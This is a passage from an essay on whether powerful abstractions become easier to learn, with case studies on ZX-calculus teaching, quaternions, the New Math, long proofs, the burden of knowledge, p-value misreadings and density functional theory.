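Next she applies a Hadamard gate to the first qubit. It turns |0⟩ into |0⟩ + |1⟩ and |1⟩ into |0⟩ − |1⟩, which makes eight terms. Sorted by Alice's two qubits, they are

|00⟩(a|0⟩ + b|1⟩) + |01⟩(a|1⟩ + b|0⟩) + |10⟩(a|0⟩ − b|1⟩) + |11⟩(a|1⟩ − b|0⟩).

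Alice measures both her qubits and tells Bob the result. If the result is 00, Bob already has the right state. If it is 01, he swaps |0⟩ and |1⟩. If it is 10, he changes the sign of the |1⟩ part, and if it is 11, he does both.

In the diagram, time runs up the page. The entangled pair is a wire bent into a U, because its two ends always agree, and Alice's result 00 is the same bend upside down. Her qubit enters at the bottom left, and Bob's leaves at the top right:

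```
  ╭───╮   │            │
  │   │   │     =      │
  │   ╰───╯            │
```

Pulling the wire straight shows that Alice's state arrives at Bob's end. After any other result, the wire also carries a red spider, a green one or both, each with an angle of 180°. Bob adds matching spiders, which fuse with Alice's. Each pair of angles adds up to 360°, which is the same as no angle, and a two-legged spider with no angle is a plain wire.

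*Quantum Picturalism* (Dündar-Coecke, Yeh and colleagues, 2023) compares a longer version of this proof with a master's student's handwritten algebra, which it calls "much more arcane". That is a little unfair to algebra, since the algebraic proof above took only three lines. But to follow those lines you have to know what the symbols mean and keep track of eight terms, and you may still not see why the proof works, which the wire makes clear.

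A beginner could also misread the picture. Bob can't recover the state until Alice's message arrives, but the middle stretch of wire runs down the page, as if the state had travelled back in time from her measurement to the creation of the pair.

### The 2023 experiment

According to *Kindergarden quantum mechanics graduates* (2021), Coecke had predicted long before that school students using pictures could outperform teachers using the standard algebra. The experiment he and his colleagues ran in 2023 tested whether teenagers could learn the pictures at all, and it involved no teachers.

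The team advertised to about 26 British schools and on social media and received 734 applications in three weeks. Selection was only partly random. The team removed ineligible applicants and asked the others whether they could attend every tutorial. It then drew 75 at random from those who said yes, while requiring fluent English and two free hours a week and balancing the sexes. Fourteen withdrew before the start, and others joined from a waiting list. Sixty-two students took part in the first three weeks, and 54 finished.

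The students were aged 16 to 18, and about four fifths said they knew little or nothing about quantum theory. They had 16 hours of online training over eight weeks, with a recorded lecture and an hour's tutorial each week. The only mathematics they needed in advance was adding angles. They did not need matrices, which schools in England teach only in Further Mathematics, a subject that 4.7% of A-level students in state schools took in 2021.

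The students then had three weeks to do an exam at home, and could consult a table of the rules. Nearly all the questions came from past Oxford postgraduate exams, with the terminology changed and the parts about probabilities removed. Students had to simplify circuits of three and four qubits, work out when measurement results would agree, and design a procedure for turning an entangled state shared by several people into an entangled pair shared by two of them. Solving the hardest part with matrices would have required an array of 256 complex numbers.

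The headline figures, an 82% pass rate and 48% with a distinction (a mark of 70 or more), exclude students who failed a two-part "canary" question. That question required little more than one use of fusion and one of leg-chopping.

| | All 54 scripts | Without scripts that failed the canary question |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 36 (67%) | 82% |
| Distinction | 20 (37%) | 48% |

Coecke and colleagues say they excluded those students because they had made very little effort. This is plausible, since everyone who submitted an exam got a certificate however badly they did. But according to the same paper, students had to pass the canary question to pass the exam, so those who failed it failed the exam and should be counted in the total. The left-hand column is therefore the fairer result. If the eight students who dropped out after the third week are also counted, 36 of 62 passed, or 58%.

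We can believe that these students learned something even without a comparison group, because hardly anyone could answer questions about spiders without such a course. The students who finished were all volunteers, and two thirds of them reached the pass mark on questions written for postgraduates. It is less clear what they learned. When asked which tutorials they had understood best, 50 of the 54 named the one that introduced spiders, but only 13 named the second tutorial on teleportation and nine named the one on causality. One student wanted more on "how the system connects to physics".

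### Did they beat Oxford postgraduates?

In an early summary, *High schoolers excel at Oxford post-graduate quantum exam*, the team of Coecke, Kissinger and colleagues called the results better than typical Oxford averages. Wolfson College's *Demystifying the quantum world with Emeritus Fellow, Bob Coecke* (2025) repeated the claim and said the postgraduates were in mathematics and computer science, while a University of Oxford news item said they were in physics. Neither the summary nor Wolfson's page gives the postgraduates' average. The school students averaged 58 out of 100 across all 54 scripts, which is a pass but not a merit.

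In the full study, Dündar-Coecke and colleagues are much more careful. They write that a proper comparison would need a larger study that controlled for the differences between the groups. Some differences favoured the postgraduates, who had three times as many lecture hours and whose whole course grade depended on the exam. The school students had other exams to prepare for and were not allowed to talk to one another outside tutorials. However, the team had adapted the exam to the school students' shorter course.

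Even a well-controlled comparison with these postgraduates would not show that pictures are easier than algebra, because Oxford's postgraduate course also teaches the pictures. A test of Coecke's old prediction would have to give the same problems to people trained in pictures and people trained in algebra, and the problems would have to suit both methods. The study describes one circuit problem as multiplying 16-by-16 matrices, but the 2026 paper acknowledges that applying the gates one at a time is fairly straightforward.

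All three markers had helped develop the method, and two of them, Coecke and Stefano Gogioso, wrote the course book. Coecke and Aleks Kissinger marked every script without seeing the names or each other's marks, and Gogioso marked ten on which they disagreed. Quantinuum, the quantum computing company where Coecke was chief scientist, funded the experiment, and ten of the study's 15 authors list it as an affiliation. Coecke marked more generously than Kissinger, but about 65% of all the scripts passed whichever marks the team used. An outsider might still have been stricter than all three.

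The study also suggests that students can do well without being good at school mathematics, because exam scores did not correlate significantly with mathematics grades. But the correlation was 0.27 among only 37 students, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about 0.5.

### Lahore and Hertfordshire

Later courses have dealt with some of the first course's practical problems. About 50 students attended a four-week summer school in Lahore, Pakistan, in 2025. Many were used to classrooms that discourage questions, but Anwar (2026), in *How pictures can help school students learn quantum physics*, reports that 80% of those who completed the summer school asked or answered questions. The students took final exams, but Anwar does not give their marks.

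In July 2026 about 45 students aged 16 to 18 spent five days at the University of Hertfordshire. The organisers, Borsten and Pise, report in *Can a 16-year-old really understand quantum teleportation?* that by the end the students could work through the whole teleportation protocol, and that one of them explained it to the class. They say they are convinced that 16-year-olds can learn quantum theory, and that an optional graduate-level exam, which had not yet taken place, would test this. Neither this course nor the one in Lahore was fully independent of the 2023 study, because Muhammad Hamza Waseem of Quantinuum, who co-wrote that study, lectured in Lahore and helped develop the Hertfordshire programme.

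A Greek programme for schools has added parts of the method, and Coecke and colleagues mention plans to adapt it in Colorado, Ghana, Morocco and South Africa. The most useful follow-up would be a trial that randomly assigned similar volunteers to learn with diagrams or by another method. Good alternatives to test include the Quantum Quest course, which teaches vectors and bra-ket notation to people aged 16 to 20 in five weeks, and Terry Rudolph's "misty states", which represent qubits as shapes passing through boxes and use very little mathematics.

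### How much of quantum theory?

The course covers entanglement, measurement, teleportation and the basics of quantum computing. It leaves out the Schrödinger equation and detailed treatment of quantum algorithms. A student who finishes it can simplify a circuit but can't calculate the energies of a vibrating molecule, which physicists could do in 1926. Mathematicians have extended the completeness proof beyond qubits to every system that a finite list of numbers can describe, but this excludes an electron spread out in space.

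Students now need much less mathematics to start learning this part of quantum theory. Quantum theory courses usually require matrices and complex numbers, which many students meet only at university. Specialists took nearly twenty years to get from their first papers to a course that assumed only angles, and in the meantime they used the diagrams in their own research.

Whether the diagrams save a student effort depends on what the student does next. A programmer or a curious teenager may never need more than the sixteen hours. A future physicist will have to learn the matrices and differential equations anyway, so the diagrams are extra work for her unless they make the rest easier to learn. Nobody has followed the students of 2023 long enough to find out whether the diagrams help in this way.

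## Which abstractions stayed hard, and has research become easier to enter?

Calculus, category theory and Feynman's diagrams all found users, which is partly why people still write about them. Judging abstractions in general from such cases is survivorship bias. If teachers find an easy way into only three of ten equally difficult abstractions, those three end up in textbooks. Correcting for this means looking for the other seven, but nobody keeps a list of them. The best records of abstractions that stayed hard tend to come from cases where somebody had publicly promised a simplification.

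### Quaternions and vectors

The Irish mathematician William Rowan Hamilton discovered quaternions in 1843 and spent the rest of his life promoting them. A quaternion has four parts, w + xi + yj + zk, where w, x, y and z are ordinary numbers and

i² = j² = k² = ijk = −1.

It follows that ij = k but ji = −k, so the order of multiplication matters. The last three parts can represent an arrow in space, such as a force or a velocity. Multiplying the arrow i + 2j + 3k by the arrow 4i + 5j + 6k gives

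−32 − 3i + 6j − 3k.

Physicists mostly wanted the two halves of this answer separately. The number, without its minus sign, gives the work a force does along a path. The arrow −3i + 6j − 3k is at right angles to the other two, and physicists use such arrows to represent the turning effect of a force. In the 1880s Josiah Willard Gibbs at Yale and Oliver Heaviside, a self-taught English telegraph engineer, independently turned the two halves into separate operations, now called the dot product and the cross product. They dropped the quaternion that had joined the halves, as well as the minus sign, which had made the square of every velocity negative.

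Hamilton's chief disciple, Peter Guthrie Tait, called Gibbs's system a "hermaphrodite monster", and the two sides argued in the journal *Nature* in the early 1890s. Lord Kelvin, who preferred to write out all three coordinates, thought that vectors had "never been of the slightest use to any creature". Physicists adopted vectors anyway, and physics students still learn them.

Users gained a smaller system to learn, but they gave up some good algebra. With cross products, grouping matters: i × (i × j) is −j, while (i × i) × j is zero. With quaternions both groupings give −j. Quaternions also handle rotations well. To turn something 90° about the k axis and then 90° about the i axis, you multiply

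½(1 + i)(1 + k) = ½(1 + i − j + k).

The result's first term, ½, is the cosine of half the angle, so the two turns equal a single turn of 120° about the direction i − j + k. Dot and cross products don't give such a quick way to combine rotations. Computer graphics programmers and engineers who steer spacecraft combine rotations constantly, and they went back to quaternions in the later twentieth century.

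An abstraction that kept only the parts of quaternions most people needed displaced the more unified original, much as Slater's determinants displaced group theory for a while. Quaternions were not much easier in 1990 than in 1890, but more people had a problem that made them worth learning.

### The New Math

Hamilton's followers had asked only scientists to learn something new, but from the late 1950s American reformers tried to teach schoolchildren the ideas that research mathematicians had used to rebuild their subject. Some reformers had started earlier, but the Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 brought public attention and government money. The largest project, the School Mathematics Study Group, began in 1958 under the mathematician Edward Begle and wrote textbooks that were widely imitated.

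The reformers thought that pupils who understood the structure of mathematics would have less to memorise and could cope better with unfamiliar problems. Children therefore learned about sets, the difference between a number and the numeral that represents it, and arithmetic in other bases. In base eight, the places are worth 1, 8 and 64 instead of 1, 10 and 100, so 342 − 173 is 147 instead of 169. You can't take 3 from 2, so you borrow an eight instead of a ten. A pupil may have learned to subtract in base ten by memorising the steps, but one who can also do it in base eight probably understands borrowing.

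The mathematician Morris Kline attacked the reform in *Why Johnny Can't Add* (1973). In his opening scene, a teacher asks why 2 + 3 = 3 + 2. The pupils answer that both sides equal 5, and the teacher says they are wrong because the correct reason is the commutative law of addition. Kline argued more broadly that people need plenty of experience with particular numbers before they can learn anything from a general law about them. Seven-year-olds lack the experience with particular cases that Steenrod had when he met category theory.

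The evidence on pupils is less damning than Kline's book. In the 1960s, Begle's group followed more than 100,000 pupils for up to five years. Pupils with traditional textbooks generally did better at computation, while those with the group's own textbooks tended to do better on comprehension questions. Some of the other modern textbooks produced poor results all round. Neither difference is conclusive, because schools chose their own textbooks and the people running the study had written some of them, but pupils do seem to have learned what their books emphasised.

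Critics also pointed to the SAT, on which the average mathematics score fell from 502 in 1963 to 466 in 1980. But the average verbal score fell further, from 478 to 424, and teaching sets in mathematics classes could not explain that. A wider range of students had also begun to take the test.

By the mid-1970s many American schools were going "back to basics". Defenders of the New Math replied that most classrooms had never really tried it. A national committee reported in 1975 that many teachers were still teaching much as they had been taught themselves. If so, the episode provides little evidence about whether children can learn these ideas, but some evidence about how much work it takes to introduce them. Most of the roughly one million elementary school teachers in the United States would have had to learn the ideas first, as would parents who wanted to help with homework.

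### Five hundred pages, then six

A cruder measure of difficulty in research mathematics is the length of a proof. In 1799 the Italian mathematician Paolo Ruffini took about 500 pages to argue that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree. Most mathematicians ignored his argument, which also had a gap. In 1824 Niels Henrik Abel proved the result in six pages.

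Abel was paying for the printing himself and kept his proof short by leaving out so much that few people could follow it. The version he published two years later took about 20 pages. The idea of a group, which Évariste Galois introduced soon afterwards, did more to explain the result. In the 1960s, Vladimir Arnold found a way to teach a proof to Moscow school pupils.

Arnold's proof starts by changing the coefficients of an equation smoothly and then bringing them back to where they began. The equation has the same solutions as before, but they may have swapped places. Two such round trips can be combined by making the first, then the second, then the first backwards and the second backwards. A formula with one layer of root signs always returns to its original value after this combination, a formula with two layers returns after a combination of such combinations, and so on. With four solutions,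 every solution is always back in its place by the third round of combining. With five, some combinations still move the solutions after any number of rounds, because a rotation of three solutions can always be made by combining two other such rotations. Any formula of this kind therefore returns to its original value after some combination that still moves the solutions, so the formula cannot be right.

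Other long proofs have had different fates:

| Result | Original proof | Later proof |
|---|---|---|
| No general formula for fifth-degree equations (1799) | 500 pages, with a gap | 6 pages, or about 20 with more explanation |
| Lasker–Noether theorem, on breaking up certain algebraic systems (1905) | 98 pages | Less than a page |
| Resolution of singularities, on smoothing out sharp points of shapes (1964) | 216 pages | 10 to 20 pages |
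| Odd order theorem, on groups with an odd number of members (1963) | 255 pages | About as long |
| Classification of finite simple groups (1983, with a gap filled in 2004) | 10,000 to 20,000 pages | About 5,000 planned |

The one-page proof of the Lasker–Noether theorem is the kind of advance Hilbert had in mind. Emmy Noether realised that the argument needed only one property, that you cannot keep enlarging certain collections forever. A student still has to learn the definitions before reading that page, so the table understates how much a beginner has to learn. But the same definitions are also used for hundreds of other theorems.

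Class field theory has been harder to simplify. It dates from the early twentieth century and describes an important family of number systems that extend the ordinary fractions. Kevin Buzzard notes in *Where is mathematics going?* that its proofs still take a whole graduate textbook to explain. He adds in *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (2026) that there are still no short proofs and that the theory is "proving difficult to compress". Strong mathematicians have been rewriting and teaching it for generations, so neglect doesn't explain the difficulty. The theory comes close to refuting the idea that powerful abstractions always become simple, but its users are nearly all number theorists, and they have no easier alternative.

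### The enormous theorem

Some of the groups that physicists resisted in the 1920s are infinite, but others are finite, like the group of a cube's 24 rotations. Every finite group breaks down into simple groups, roughly as every whole number breaks down into primes. The smallest simple group that doesn't come from repeating a single rotation consists of 60 ways to rearrange five things, and it is the reason fifth-degree equations have no general formula. The classification places every finite simple group in one of a few infinite families or among 26 exceptions.

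That statement is short enough for any mathematician to use. The proof, according to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), covers roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Daniel Gorenstein, who had coordinated much of the work, announced in the early 1980s that it was complete, but the proof of one case still had a gap. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled it in 2004 with a proof of 1,221 pages. Hardly anyone can have read the whole proof of the classification. In *Big mathematics*, Remmert and Waldecker (2026) treat the classification as possibly the first example of "big mathematics" and discuss how much it depended on trust and consensus. Mathematicians rely on trust for smaller results too, since no researcher can personally verify everything that new work needs (Simons Foundation, *From Trust to Verification*, 2026).

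Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon started a second-generation proof in the 1980s. Unlike the first generation, they knew the final list of groups and could plan the whole argument in advance. Ten volumes had appeared by 2023, and the authors expected a total of about 5,000 pages, roughly a third of the original. The work has taken more than forty years, and 5,000 pages is still far more than most people can learn alongside other work.

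A better concept might shorten it further. Fusion systems keep only the part of a group's structure that can be seen using a single prime number. The idea began in topology and another branch of algebra. Henke and Liebeck, in *Finite Groups, Fusion Systems and Applications*, describe a programme that could use it to find a new proof of part of the classification.

In October 2026 Axiom, an AI company, released a version of the whole proof in Lean, a proof assistant (software that checks every step of a formally written proof). Its staff directed dozens of AI agents, which produced about 43.1 million lines in 24 days. That is nearly 2,900 lines for each page of the original proof, and over twice the 17 million lines that *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) gives for the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups,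 formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues say they followed the first-generation proof except where they found a problem in a published argument and had to take another route. Mathematicians can now be much more confident that the classification is right, but anyone who wants to know why still has to read thousands of pages.

### Mochizuki's theory

In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University posted four long papers on what he called inter-universal Teichmüller theory, or IUT. He said it proved the abc conjecture, which is about positive whole numbers a, b and c that have no common factor and satisfy a + b = c. The conjecture compares c with r, the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c. For 3 + 125 = 128, those primes are 2, 3 and 5, so r is 30, much less than c. The conjecture limits how far c can exceed r. For any ε > 0, there would be a constant K such that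 c is never more than K × r^(1 + ε).

Few mathematicians could follow the theory. In 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix, specialists in related subjects, spent several days with Mochizuki in Kyoto and reported a gap they did not think he could repair. He replied that they had misunderstood him, and his own institute's journal published the papers in 2021.

The dispute was still open in July 2026. Project LANA, an international group based at ZEN University in Japan, has been working since 2023 to put the theory into a form that Lean can check. According to ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026), many members cannot see how Corollary 3.12 follows from the theorem before it. At that point Mochizuki treats two calculations as "tautologically equivalent", and the papers do not clearly explain why. The group says there may be a gap, or its members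 may not yet understand the theory deeply enough.

Peter Woit's *Various and Sundry* (2026) is more critical. Woit, who describes his opinion as a non-expert's, thinks LANA has confirmed a gap exactly where Scholze and Stix found one. A reader replied with passages from LANA's full report, which argues that Scholze and Stix's objection does not by itself defeat Mochizuki's strategy, but acknowledges that the group has no proof of the statement the strategy needs. Mochizuki is writing Lean code for the disputed step himself, and his *On the Formalization of IUT* (2026) presents Lean as a tool for communication as well as verification.

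Mathematicians may learn whether abc is true without settling any of this. In December 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that he and an anonymous collaborator, making very heavy use of the AI model Claude, had proved abc and dozens of other results with a new framework. When the Chinese portal NetEase (网易) published its report *刚刚，Claude爆破数论领域，宣称解决abc猜想等数十个数学难题* (2026), he had released 41 files of theorem statements but no proofs.

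I would not count IUT for or against the claim that powerful abstractions become simpler. If the step fails, people found the proof hard to understand because part of it was missing. If the step works, experts have spent fourteen years failing to learn a correct theory, which would be a remarkable counterexample. An outsider cannot easily tell which is the case, and for a long time the experts could not agree either.

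### Do newcomers reach the frontier sooner?

Individual cases can't show whether simplification outpaces the accumulation of knowledge overall. But if better concepts reduced the total amount a researcher has to learn, training should get shorter. The economist Benjamin Jones has studied this for two decades, and nearly everything he has measured suggests the opposite.

Jones (2009), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*, starts from the observation that nobody is born at the frontier of knowledge. If knowledge accumulates, each generation has more to learn before reaching it. People can study for longer, or they can specialise more narrowly and work in larger teams to cover the same ground. Jones's 2005 working paper tested six predictions of this kind against data on individual inventors, and the data were consistent with all six. Among American inventors in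 the last quarter of the twentieth century, the age at first patent rose by about 0.6 years per decade and team size by about 17% per decade. Inventors also became less likely to switch fields.

Jones (2010), in *Age and Great Invention*, found a similar delay among Nobel Prize winners and famous inventors. Over the twentieth century, the age at which they began to do important work rose from about 23 to about 31. They did not make up for the late start by staying productive longer, and the delay closely tracked the age at which they got their doctorates.

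Mathematics is a useful check because mathematicians rarely need large teams to run expensive equipment. Brendel and Schweitzer (2019), in *The Burden of Knowledge in Mathematics*, followed 48,851 researchers who had published in ten leading mathematics journals over 64 years. They too found that, over time, researchers were older when they first published in these journals, worked in larger teams and cited more earlier work. Economists show the same trends over 45 years, and have also become less likely to change fields.

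Even *against the burden of knowledge*, an online essay that rejects Jones's explanation, describes much the same trends. But over this period universities also trained far more people than they could employ permanently, so many young scientists spent years in temporary jobs whether or not they had more to learn. Email also made it easier to write papers with people elsewhere. Crowding may explain some of the specialisation. Scientists who began their careers in 1975 contributed to 40% fewer areas in their first thirty years than those who began in 1945, and they narrowed their range where they had many peers. A scientist in a crowded field has good reason to pick a small topic even if the whole field is easy to learn.

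These explanations could all be true, and nobody has cleanly separated them. The growing reference lists fit Jones's account best, though papers to cite have also become much easier to find. Newcomers probably have more to learn, but nobody knows how many of the extra years this explains.

The total amount to learn can also grow while every topic becomes easier. Suppose newcomers to a field need 100 weeks of study. Over the next decade, better concepts and textbooks cut this by 20%, to 80 weeks, but research adds 30 weeks of new material, so the next generation needs 110. If every decade brings the same 20% cut and another 30 weeks of material, the total rises to 118, then about 124, and slowly approaches 150. A good student can now learn in a year or two most of the calculus that Leibniz and the Bernoullis knew in 1700, but that is no longer enough to reach the frontier of research.

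Physics research seems to have become easier to enter during at least one period. Jones and Bruce Weinberg reported in 2011 that the share of Nobel-winning physics done by people aged 30 or under peaked at 31% in 1923, around when quantum theory was taking shape. Heisenberg was 23 when he began matrix mechanics. A plausible reason is that much of what older physicists knew about atoms had stopped being useful, so a student who had never learned it was at little disadvantage. Hilbert had said that real advances let people discard older and more complicated work, and physicists could do so for a few years. As they built on the new theory, students had more to learn, and by 2000 hardly any prize-winning physics came from people under 30.

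## Can people use an abstraction well without understanding it?

Black-box use means getting correct results from a method without knowing why it works or when it fails. Occasional users rarely have time to learn why a method works. Whitehead counted it as progress when people could perform operations without thinking about them. Sullivan's calculus students mostly got their routine problems right whether or not they could explain an integral. Black-box use can reduce the effort of getting started more than a better explanation could, because the user skips the explanation. Nobody has counted, but this may be the most common way an abstraction becomes "easy".

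Scientists use two methods this way on a huge scale, significance testing and density functional theory, and the results have been quite different.

### What a p-value is

Suppose a researcher randomly gives some patients a drug and others a placebo, and the drug group does better. The difference could be due to luck. A significance test assumes a null hypothesis, usually that the drug does nothing, and calculates the probability that luck alone would produce a difference at least this large. That probability is the p-value. By convention, researchers call a result "statistically significant" if p is below 0.05.

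A p-value is calculated by assuming that the null hypothesis is true, so it can't be the probability that the null hypothesis is true. Gigerenzer (2018), in *Statistical Rituals*, gives the example of a die that lands on six twice in two throws. For a fair die the chance of this is 1/36, so p is about 0.03. This doesn't mean that 97% of further pairs of throws will be double sixes. Nor does it mean there is a 97% chance that the die is loaded, since nearly all dice are fair.

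### A significant result that is probably false

How often a significant result is wrong depends on two numbers that the p-value doesn't contain. One is the share of tested hypotheses that are true. The other is the test's power, the chance that it detects a real effect.

Colquhoun (2014), in *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values*, imagines testing 1,000 drugs of which only 100 work. Of the 900 that don't work, 5%, or 45, give a significant result by chance. If the tests have 20% power, 20 of the 100 drugs that work also give a significant result, so 45 of the 65 significant results (69%) are false. With 80% power, there would be 80 true results and 45 false ones, so 36% would be false.

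A power of 20% is plausible, since Gigerenzer cites an analysis of 730 neuroscience studies whose median power was 21%. The assumption that only a tenth of the drugs work is more of a guess. Loiselle and Ramchandra (2015), in *A counterview of 'An investigation of the false discovery rate'*, call it "wholly unrealistic", though they admit they don't know the true share either. If half the drugs work, 6% of significant results are false at 80% power, and 20% are false at 20% power. A researcher with a single significant result usually can't tell which of these situations applies. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, added bias and competition between research teams to this kind of calculation and reached the conclusion in his title.

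### Six false statements

Haller and Krauss (2002), in *Misinterpretations of Significance*, tested what psychologists think a significant result means. They asked 113 people at six German universities to imagine an experiment that compares two groups and gives p = 0.01, then mark six statements about the result as true or false. All six are false, and the instructions said this was possible. The students among them had all passed a course that covered significance tests. Gigerenzer, Krauss and Vitouch (2004), in *The Null Ritual*, presented the results alongside those of Michael Oakes, who had asked 70 British academic psychologists the same question in the 1980s.

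| Percentage who marked the statement true | Students (44) | Lecturers and professors not teaching statistics (39) | Statistics teachers (30) | British psychologists (70) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The null hypothesis is definitely false | 34 | 15 | 10 | 1 |
| You know the probability that the null hypothesis is true | 32 | 26 | 17 | 36 |
| Your own hypothesis is definitely true | 20 | 13 | 10 | 6 |
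| You can work out the probability that your own hypothesis is true | 59 | 33 | 33 | 66 |
| If you reject the null hypothesis, you know the probability that this is a mistake | 68 | 67 | 73 | 86 |
| If you repeated the experiment many times, 99% of the results would be significant | 41 | 49 | 37 | 60 |
| At least one of the six | 100 | 90 | 80 | 97 |

The fifth statement fooled the most people in every group, and it is also the easiest to misread. A researcher does know how often the test rejects a true null hypothesis, but this differs from how often a rejection is a mistake. In the drug example, the two figures were 5% and 69%. Even ignoring the fifth statement, at least 37% of the statistics teachers made a mistake, because that many accepted the sixth.

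Later surveys found much the same. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found misreadings in every group, including statisticians. In two large Chinese samples, 99% and 89% of people got at least one of six statements wrong. Methods teachers in Italy and Chile did better, at 56%, but there were only 18 of them, and only 7% of the psychologists contacted for that survey replied. Some of the questionnaires were faulty. One asked what a p-value is and offered three answers, all wrong, including the one marked as correct.

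Warnings don't seem to help much. In an Israeli study, students read a classic article about these mistakes, but only 13% chose the option "none of the answers is correct".

### The null ritual

Gigerenzer blames the textbooks. The statistician Ronald Fisher treated the p-value as a measure of evidence, which a scientist should weigh afresh in each case. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson wanted a rule for making decisions, and the user had to choose it in advance by balancing false alarms against missed effects. From the 1940s, psychologists who wrote textbooks merged the two into a single recipe and usually left out the names. Gigerenzer calls it the "null ritual":

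1. Set up a null hypothesis of no difference, without saying what your own theory predicts.
2. If p is below 0.05, reject the null hypothesis and accept your theory.
3. Always do this.

No statistician had proposed this procedure. According to Gigerenzer and colleagues, one textbook author dropped his chapter on a rival approach because his publisher wanted a cookbook. Another textbook described power as "too difficult to discuss". Slater's determinants also left out most of a theory, but physicists at the time didn't need the missing parts, whereas a researcher who has never heard of power can't see why a significant result from a tiny experiment deserves suspicion. In 1962 Jacob Cohen reported that studies in a leading psychology journal had a median power of 46% to detect a medium-sized effect. A quarter of a century later, the median in the same journal was 37%.

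*The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016) was the first time the American Statistical Association took a position on a specific statistical practice. It sets out six principles. A p-value can indicate how badly the data fit a model. It is not the probability that a hypothesis is true, and it doesn't measure how large or important an effect is. Researchers should report every analysis they ran, and should not base conclusions only on whether p passes a threshold or treat a p-value on its own as good evidence.

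Wasserstein and Lazar say that none of this was new. They cite the statistician George Cobb's observation that colleges teach the 0.05 threshold because journals use it, and scientists use it because their colleges taught it. The statistician Jeff Leek thought p-values were the wrong target, because most people who analyse data have no proper training in it and would presumably misuse a replacement too. Research on confidence intervals, which give a range of values for an effect and which many reformers prefer, lends his view some support. When Dutch psychology researchers judged six false statements about a confidence interval, only 3% recognised all six as false.

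### What the rules do guarantee

Three years later, an editorial in the American Statistical Association's journal told scientists to stop using the words "statistically significant". The association's president appointed a task force, and the *ASA President's Task Force Statement on Statistical Significance and Replicability* defended p-values and significance tests as important tools when "properly applied and interpreted".

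*Statistical significance and its critics* (Mayo and Hand, 2022) gives the fuller defence. If researchers fix the threshold at 0.05 in advance and the test's assumptions hold, they will reject a true null hypothesis at most 5% of the time, whether or not they understand this guarantee. The drug example is consistent with it, since 45 is exactly 5% of 900.

But the researcher has to follow the rules, which is hard without knowing what they are for. Someone who measures 20 unrelated outcomes for a useless drug has a 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64% chance of finding at least one significant result. Reporting only that result breaks the guarantee, though the researcher may think they are being thorough. Mayo and Hand argue that abolishing thresholds would make this worse, because researchers could then count any outcome as evidence. They are probably right, but they are defending tests used with judgment, and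 they also say that an isolated significant result isn't enough to establish even that an effect is real.

Geneticists made the procedure safer for people who follow it mechanically. Colquhoun mentions that studies searching the whole genome for variants linked to a disease were once notorious for false positives. The usual threshold in these studies is now 0.00000005, which is 0.05 divided by a million, roughly the number of independent tests in one search. A geneticist can apply this threshold without working out the correction.

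### Density functional theory

Chemists want to know a molecule's energy because it determines the molecule's shape and which reactions it will undergo. Schrödinger's equation gives the energy in principle, but its wave describes all the electrons at once. Each electron has three coordinates, so the wave for water, with ten electrons, depends on 30 coordinates. Recording the wave's height at ten points along each coordinate would take 10³⁰ numbers. The electron density, which is how thickly the electrons are spread at each point in space, depends on only three coordinates however many electrons there are, so recording it on the same grid takes 1,000 numbers.

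In 1964 Pierre Hohenberg and Walter Kohn proved that the electron density of a molecule in its lowest-energy state is enough to determine its energy. The chemist E. Bright Wilson gave a short argument for why. The density has a sharp peak at every nucleus, the steepness of the peak shows which element it is, and the density added up over all space gives the number of electrons. The density therefore identifies the molecule, and solving Schrödinger's equation for that molecule gives the energy.

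Unfortunately, the proof doesn't supply a formula for getting from the density to the energy. In 1965 Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham split the energy into four parts:

energy = motion of imaginary electrons that don't repel one another but have the same density + attraction to the nuclei + repulsion of the charge cloud by itself + exchange-correlation energy.

A computer can calculate the first three. The fourth corrects for everything they leave out, such as the way electrons stay apart from each other, and nobody knows its exact formula. Specialists have devised hundreds of approximations to it, known as functionals. A program starts from a guessed density, works out the average field acting on each imaginary electron, solves for the electrons one at a time, and adds up their densities to get a new total. It repeats this until the density stops changing.

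The chemist John Pople, who shared the 1998 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Kohn, led the development of Gaussian, a program first released in 1970. Density functionals became a standard option in the program in the early 1990s. A chemist who makes molecules in a laboratory can now draw one on the screen, choose a functional and a basis set (the building blocks from which the program assembles its waves), and start the calculation. In 2014, *Nature* listed the 100 most cited papers of all time, and 12 of them were about density functional theory. Most of the people citing them were surely users rather than theorists.

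### The wrong functional

Choosing a functional takes some knowledge, because each one fails on certain problems. The simplest failure involves two hydrogen nuclei that share one electron. The electron has no other electron to repel it, but the third part of the energy makes its cloud repel itself. The exact fourth part would cancel this self-repulsion, but common approximations cancel only some of it and give a badly wrong energy when the nuclei are far apart.

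B3LYP, for years the most popular functional in chemistry, also omits dispersion, a weak attraction between molecules that comes from the coordinated movement of their electrons. It predicts essentially no attraction between two stacked benzene molecules, which in reality attract each other. In 2006 the theoretical chemist Stefan Grimme showed that it even wrongly predicts that the straight chain form of octane is more stable than the most compact form.

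Specialists have largely fixed this. Since about 2010, users have been able to add a good correction for dispersion with one extra keyword and almost no extra computer time. Yet in a 2022 guide to best practice, Markus Bursch, Grimme and two colleagues still warned chemists against using B3LYP without the correction and with the small basis set 6-31G\*. The small basis set makes molecules seem to attract each other too strongly, which partly hides the missing dispersion. The result can therefore look right because the two errors cancel, and a user who has seen the method work a few times may trust it on a molecule where they don't.

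### When is black-box use safe?

Density functional theory has done better than significance testing partly because users can look up its limits. In 2017 Lars Goerigk, Grimme and colleagues tested 217 versions of functionals against about 1,500 accurately known energy differences, sorted by type of problem. A chemist can use the results to see where a functional fails without knowing why. Nobody can publish a similar list for p-values, because the chance that a significant result is false depends on how plausible the hypothesis was before the test.

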